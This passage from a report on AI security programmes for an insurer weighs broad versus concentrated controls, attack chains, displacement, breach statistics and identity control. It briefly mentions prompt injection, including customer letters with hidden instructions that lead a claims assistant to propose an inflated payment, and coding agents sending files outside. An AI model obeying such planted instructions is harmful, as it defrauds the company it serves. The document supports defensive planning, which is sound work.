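| It closes three, and all the blocked risk moves to the others | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |

Covering every surface is not automatically better than covering some. Closing three routes gives almost the same result as halving all six, so if closing three were cheaper, the finance director would be right to prefer it.

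The comparison changes if attackers switch to the routes left open. The three closed routes accounted for 15 percentage points of risk. If half of that risk moves to the three open routes, each of them rises from 5% to 7.5%, and the insurer keeps less than half of its improvement. If all of it moves, the insurer has gained nothing. Halving the risk on every route is less exposed to this problem because it leaves no surface obviously weaker than the rest, although attackers may still find one that suits them.

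The 26.5% chance of a bad year assumes that the six routes fail independently, but one stolen password might open several at once. In the extreme case, where all six always fail together, the chance falls to 5% and a bad year brings the insurer all six losses.

### One control on a chain

An attack can also pass through several surfaces in sequence. Suppose it has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). If the insurer cuts the chance for one step to 5%, the attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Cutting all four to 40% would leave 2.6%, so in this example one strong control works better than four weak ones, and it also protects surfaces it isn't on.

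The spring 2026 attack that spread from the scanner Trivy through the gateway LiteLLM to the training-data firm Mercor was a chain of this kind. If the infected scanner had been unable to reach LiteLLM's publishing token, the attackers would not have published malicious LiteLLM releases. That infrastructure control at one company would have protected laptops, servers and personal data at many others.

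But most of the companies at risk could not apply that control. Mercor could not manage LiteLLM's tokens. It could only pin its own components or limit what an intruder could reach from an infected machine. The attack also branched, and most of the affected organisations had already lost secrets through Trivy itself, so a stronger control at LiteLLM would have come too late for them.

Branches in an attack path can make a strong control nearly useless. In the four-step example, suppose an attacker who fails at the guarded step has another way to complete it, which works 40% of the time. The step then succeeds 43% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.6), and the whole attack succeeds 5.4% of the time, not far below the original 6.25%. The insurer therefore has to check for ways round a control before relying on it to protect several surfaces. These often run through the surfaces the insurer hoped to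 ignore.

### Do attackers move to weaker targets?

Criminologists call it displacement when preventing a crime in one place causes another elsewhere. The evidence on computer crime is mostly about crime moving between countries or companies, but the insurer needs to know whether a thief who can't steal a key will target the claims department instead.

*The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (2008) found that US government enforcement substantially increased attacks from other countries, but found only limited evidence that enforcement deters domestic attacks. This is evidence of displacement between the countries attacks come from, not between the surfaces they target.

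Attackers also say they move on from difficult targets. IT Business Edge's *The Economics of Cybercrime, from the Criminal's Perspective* reports a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 73% of attackers said they look for easy targets. According to the survey, a 40-hour delay is enough to make more than 60% of attackers switch to another target. The new target is probably another company, so the finding is a reason to have good defences generally, but it doesn't help the insurer much in choosing which surface to defend. Criminals who answer surveys also may not be typical.

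*Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) presents an economic model in which attackers search for the most attractive firms, weighing the bigger reward from a large firm against its better defences. This behaviour is an assumption of the model, so the model can help to work out its consequences but can't confirm that real attackers behave this way.

Verizon's full report gives only modest support to its May 2026 statement that attackers were turning to fake texts and phone calls as people got better at recognising phishing emails. In the report, 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the year before, so attackers may have added phone calls without giving up email. The widely quoted finding that mobile lures succeed 40% more often comes from simulated attacks.

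The clearest case of displacement is probably the Shai-Hulud malware, which switched from installation scripts to configuration files after npm's change in July 2026. This is only one case, and both routes were on the same surface, developers' laptops, but it shows how quickly attackers can adapt when a neighbouring route is open.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, compared firms that had suffered ransomware attacks with similar firms that hadn't, and found little difference in the "breadth" of their security. If attackers avoided broadly protected firms, the attacked firms should have had less breadth. However, the data cover which security tools and vendors a firm uses. They wouldn't show whether a firm with a dozen products for its servers also had a rule about who may change a bank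 account.

Accidental breaches don't shift to other routes when some are closed. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* cites IBM figures from 2025 in which attackers caused 51% of breaches, human error 26% and IT failure 23%. For the roughly half that were unintended, closing three routes has its full effect and leaves the risk on the open routes unchanged. A cautious planner should therefore allow for some displacement, as in the 20.9% example, without treating it as certain.

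### Where AI losses begin

Breach reports could in principle settle how much each surface matters. The two best-known ones help less than their precise figures suggest.

IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), gives the share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025, but didn't separate breaches of AI systems from the rest.

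The table matches figures from these reports to the six surfaces. The percentages have different bases, so they can't serve as a ranking.

| Surface | Related finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Model inversion, which reconstructs training data, was the costliest kind of AI incident, at $6.07 million on average | Baker Donelson |
| Software | Compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of AI breaches | IBM |
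| Infrastructure | Cloud misconfigurations caused another 27% | IBM |
| Vendors | Third parties played a part in 48% of all breaches | Verizon |
| Business processes | Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of attacks that used AI | Baker Donelson |
| Endpoints | Shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, up from 20% | Baker Donelson |

Every surface appears, which supports the premise that each can lead to a serious loss. Most of the losses also began outside the model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems. Incident rates were similar for open-source and vendor models, so using a vendor's model doesn't seem to remove the problem.

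The categories in these reports match the surfaces only loosely. A compromised plug-in could be the company's own software or a vendor's product. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) placed compromised applications, interfaces and plug-ins in the AI supply chain, while the 2026 release presents them as weaknesses in surrounding systems. Verizon's third-party figure is broad because it includes attacks through a flaw in any purchased software. It would include an attack on the insurer's search server through a flaw in Ollama, even though the platform team should have installed the update.

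The AI figures also come from small samples. If 21% of 602 organisations had an AI breach, that is about 126, and 27% of those is about 34. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% is not the chance that an ordinary company will have an AI breach. IBM also sells security products and services.

A breach enters Verizon's data only if somebody detects it and somebody reports it or makes it public. Verizon collected more data this time from ransomware and extortion campaigns, and acknowledges that common types of breach may be overrepresented. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating a share of breaches as a probability. For example, ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but this doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

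The reports' omissions are more serious for the insurer. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to somebody who shouldn't have it. When a handler approves £4,800 for £2,000 of storm damage, no data leaves the company, so this loss would not appear among the 22,000 breaches. Counts of data breaches therefore understate losses on the business process surface, which the insurer ranks as its most expensive.

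A count of AI incidents of all kinds looks different. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 reports from a public database, covering May to November 2025. Misuse, which includes deepfakes and disinformation, made up 61%, unreliable output 27% and supply-chain problems 5%. These are mostly events that became public, and many had nothing to do with a company's own systems. The paper is also inconsistent, since its methods section lists unreliable output and bias as the most common failures. Even so, the reports show that AI can cause harm without anyone breaking into a system.

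### Should money follow the largest risks?

The finance director has a good case for concentrating her budget, because a company that treated every flaw as urgent would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that attackers don't exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, and that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That would be roughly 1,400 of this year's flaws. For flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

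Organisations also have limited capacity, so staff who have to look after everything may do the important jobs late. In data that Verizon analysed, organisations had fixed only 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws a week after detecting them, and this share barely improved over several years. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

All this is a strong argument against equal effort but a weaker one for leaving a surface with no control, because the 1.4% describes individual flaws and a surface can contain many. If the insurer's servers have 50 recorded flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being among those that attackers exploit, there is about a 51% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). With 200 flaws, the chance is 94%. The insurer therefore probably has a flaw on its servers that attackers know how to exploit, though this doesn't mean that anyone will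 attack it.

The 1.4% may also be a misleading measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not report exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones. One stated reason is that more organisations may now file records, which would raise the total even if the danger had not grown. Old flaws also matter, since Verizon found that 80% of the exploited flaws that attackers used on nearly every day of the past year had entered the public record before 2024.

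It is hard to know in advance which flaws will matter. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up to run a medical records program with newly published flaws. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their being added to the public record on 8 November. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. A clinic that waited for these flaws to appear on that list before fixing them would have been open to the attacks.

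More fundamentally, these records cover only software flaws. They don't include a claims handler who approves proposals without reading them, or a bookkeeper who trusts a familiar voice on the phone. The 1.4% figure can help the platform team decide what to update first, but it is no reason for the finance director to leave the claims department without a payment limit.

Spending on the largest risk first often leads to broad coverage anyway. Suppose an insurer has six surfaces, one with a 16% chance of a loss each year and five with a 2% chance each. Every loss costs the same, and each £10,000 spent on a surface halves its chance of a loss. The first £10,000 spent on the largest risk removes eight percentage points, the second removes four and the third removes two. All six surfaces are then at 2%, and the next £10,000 removes one point whichever surface the insurer spends it on.

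If the insurer has more than £30,000, it can spread the rest over the other surfaces without losing value, and as the budget grows it soon has to do so to get the best value. With only £30,000, it should spend everything on the largest risk and leave the others alone for the year. A small company may be in this position. Its programme then has a gap, but leaving it is reasonable if somebody with the authority to accept the risk has recorded it.

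### Is identity control enough?

A more technical objection is that strong identity and access control, meaning checks on who or what is asking and what they may do, would close most attack routes on every surface. Stolen or misused credentials appeared at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon analysed, and Verizon calls them a "chokepoint". However, they were the first step in only 13%, behind software flaws at 31% and phishing at 16%. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* matches the 39% figure to controls on configuration, accounts and access.

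IBM's figures seem even more favourable. In its study, 21% of organisations had an AI breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on their AI models and data. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 32% of the organisations without such controls had an AI breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

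That eightfold difference is probably larger than the true effect of access controls. The two questions may have defined access controls differently, and people tend to judge a control as improper once it has failed. Organisations with good access controls are also likely to be careful in other ways. Still, the objection is right that access control deserves an early place in the budget. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers, who wrote that many incidents come from "basic enforcement gaps", which need no great skill to exploit.

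But access control determines who may do something, not whether they should do it in a particular case. In the £4,800 payment example, the customer was allowed to write, the assistant was allowed to read her letter and the handler was allowed to approve the proposal. The employee who sent $25 million after a faked video call was also authorised to make the transfer. And Verizon found no sign of credential abuse at any stage in 61% of the breaches it studied.

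Access control also requires several measures, not one that a company can buy once. The insurer needs permissions on passages in the search index, narrow tools for the assistant, separate keys at the gateway, restricted tokens for vendors, limits on who may approve a payment, and separate accounts for coding agents. Different people have to set up and maintain each of these. An insurer that did all of this would have a control on every surface, so this objection supports the claim that a programme covering only some surfaces is incomplete.

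### Does AI only inherit old risks?

Some security professionals doubt that AI needs a separate programme. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. For example, an agent that can read every folder is dangerous because somebody gave its account that access. On this view, a company that already manages accounts, software, suppliers and payments well has little more to do to secure AI.

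Evidence about attackers partly supports this. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques. Half of the AI-assisted techniques observed were already used by at least 55 known malicious or offensive programs, and fewer than 2.5% were rare. AI mostly helped attackers do familiar things faster. Verizon warned that this finding could soon be out of date, which seems prudent given how much models have improved since.

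AI risks would need controls even if none of them were new. The objection is about what to call the programme and who should run it. If the insurer's ordinary security programme checks the assistant's permissions, tests how it handles letters with hidden instructions and limits payments, it covers those surfaces, and a separate AI programme would add nothing.

The objection fails where the ordinary programme assumes things that AI makes untrue, such as that nobody will come across a misfiled health report or that software can keep commands separate from data. In IBM's study, breaches through prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about the difference, but it doesn't suggest that the newer attacks are a minor addition to the old ones.

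### Is every map incomplete?

The last objection is that completeness is impossible. The insurer can't list every AI tool its employees use, and its estimate of the hidden ones is uncertain. If every programme is incomplete, calling one incomplete is uninformative. Worse, directors who see a map with six tidy rows may conclude that the company has dealt with AI risk and stop asking questions.

A company can easily find out whether each of the six surfaces has an owner and at least one tested control, even though it will never have a full list of its tools. At an insurer that has missed 24 obscure tools, the IT manager can still respond when one comes to light. But if nobody is responsible for laptops, the employee who finds a hidden tool may not know whom to tell.

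A programme that covers only some surfaces can create false confidence, but better wording can reduce that danger. Directors who read "We have covered endpoints" may move on. They would learn what they are still exposed to from a more specific statement, such as "The browser warning caught 14 of 20 test pastes, and doesn't cover phones."

Incomplete lists are also a reason to have some control on every surface, because many controls work on things nobody has listed. A sandbox that blocks unknown internet addresses will stop a coding agent from sending files to a tool server the IT team has never heard of. A daily payment limit caps the loss whether the false claim came through the assistant, a forged email or an AI tool that one handler started using last week. The less the insurer trusts its list, the more it should spend on controls like these rather than on protecting only the items it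 found.
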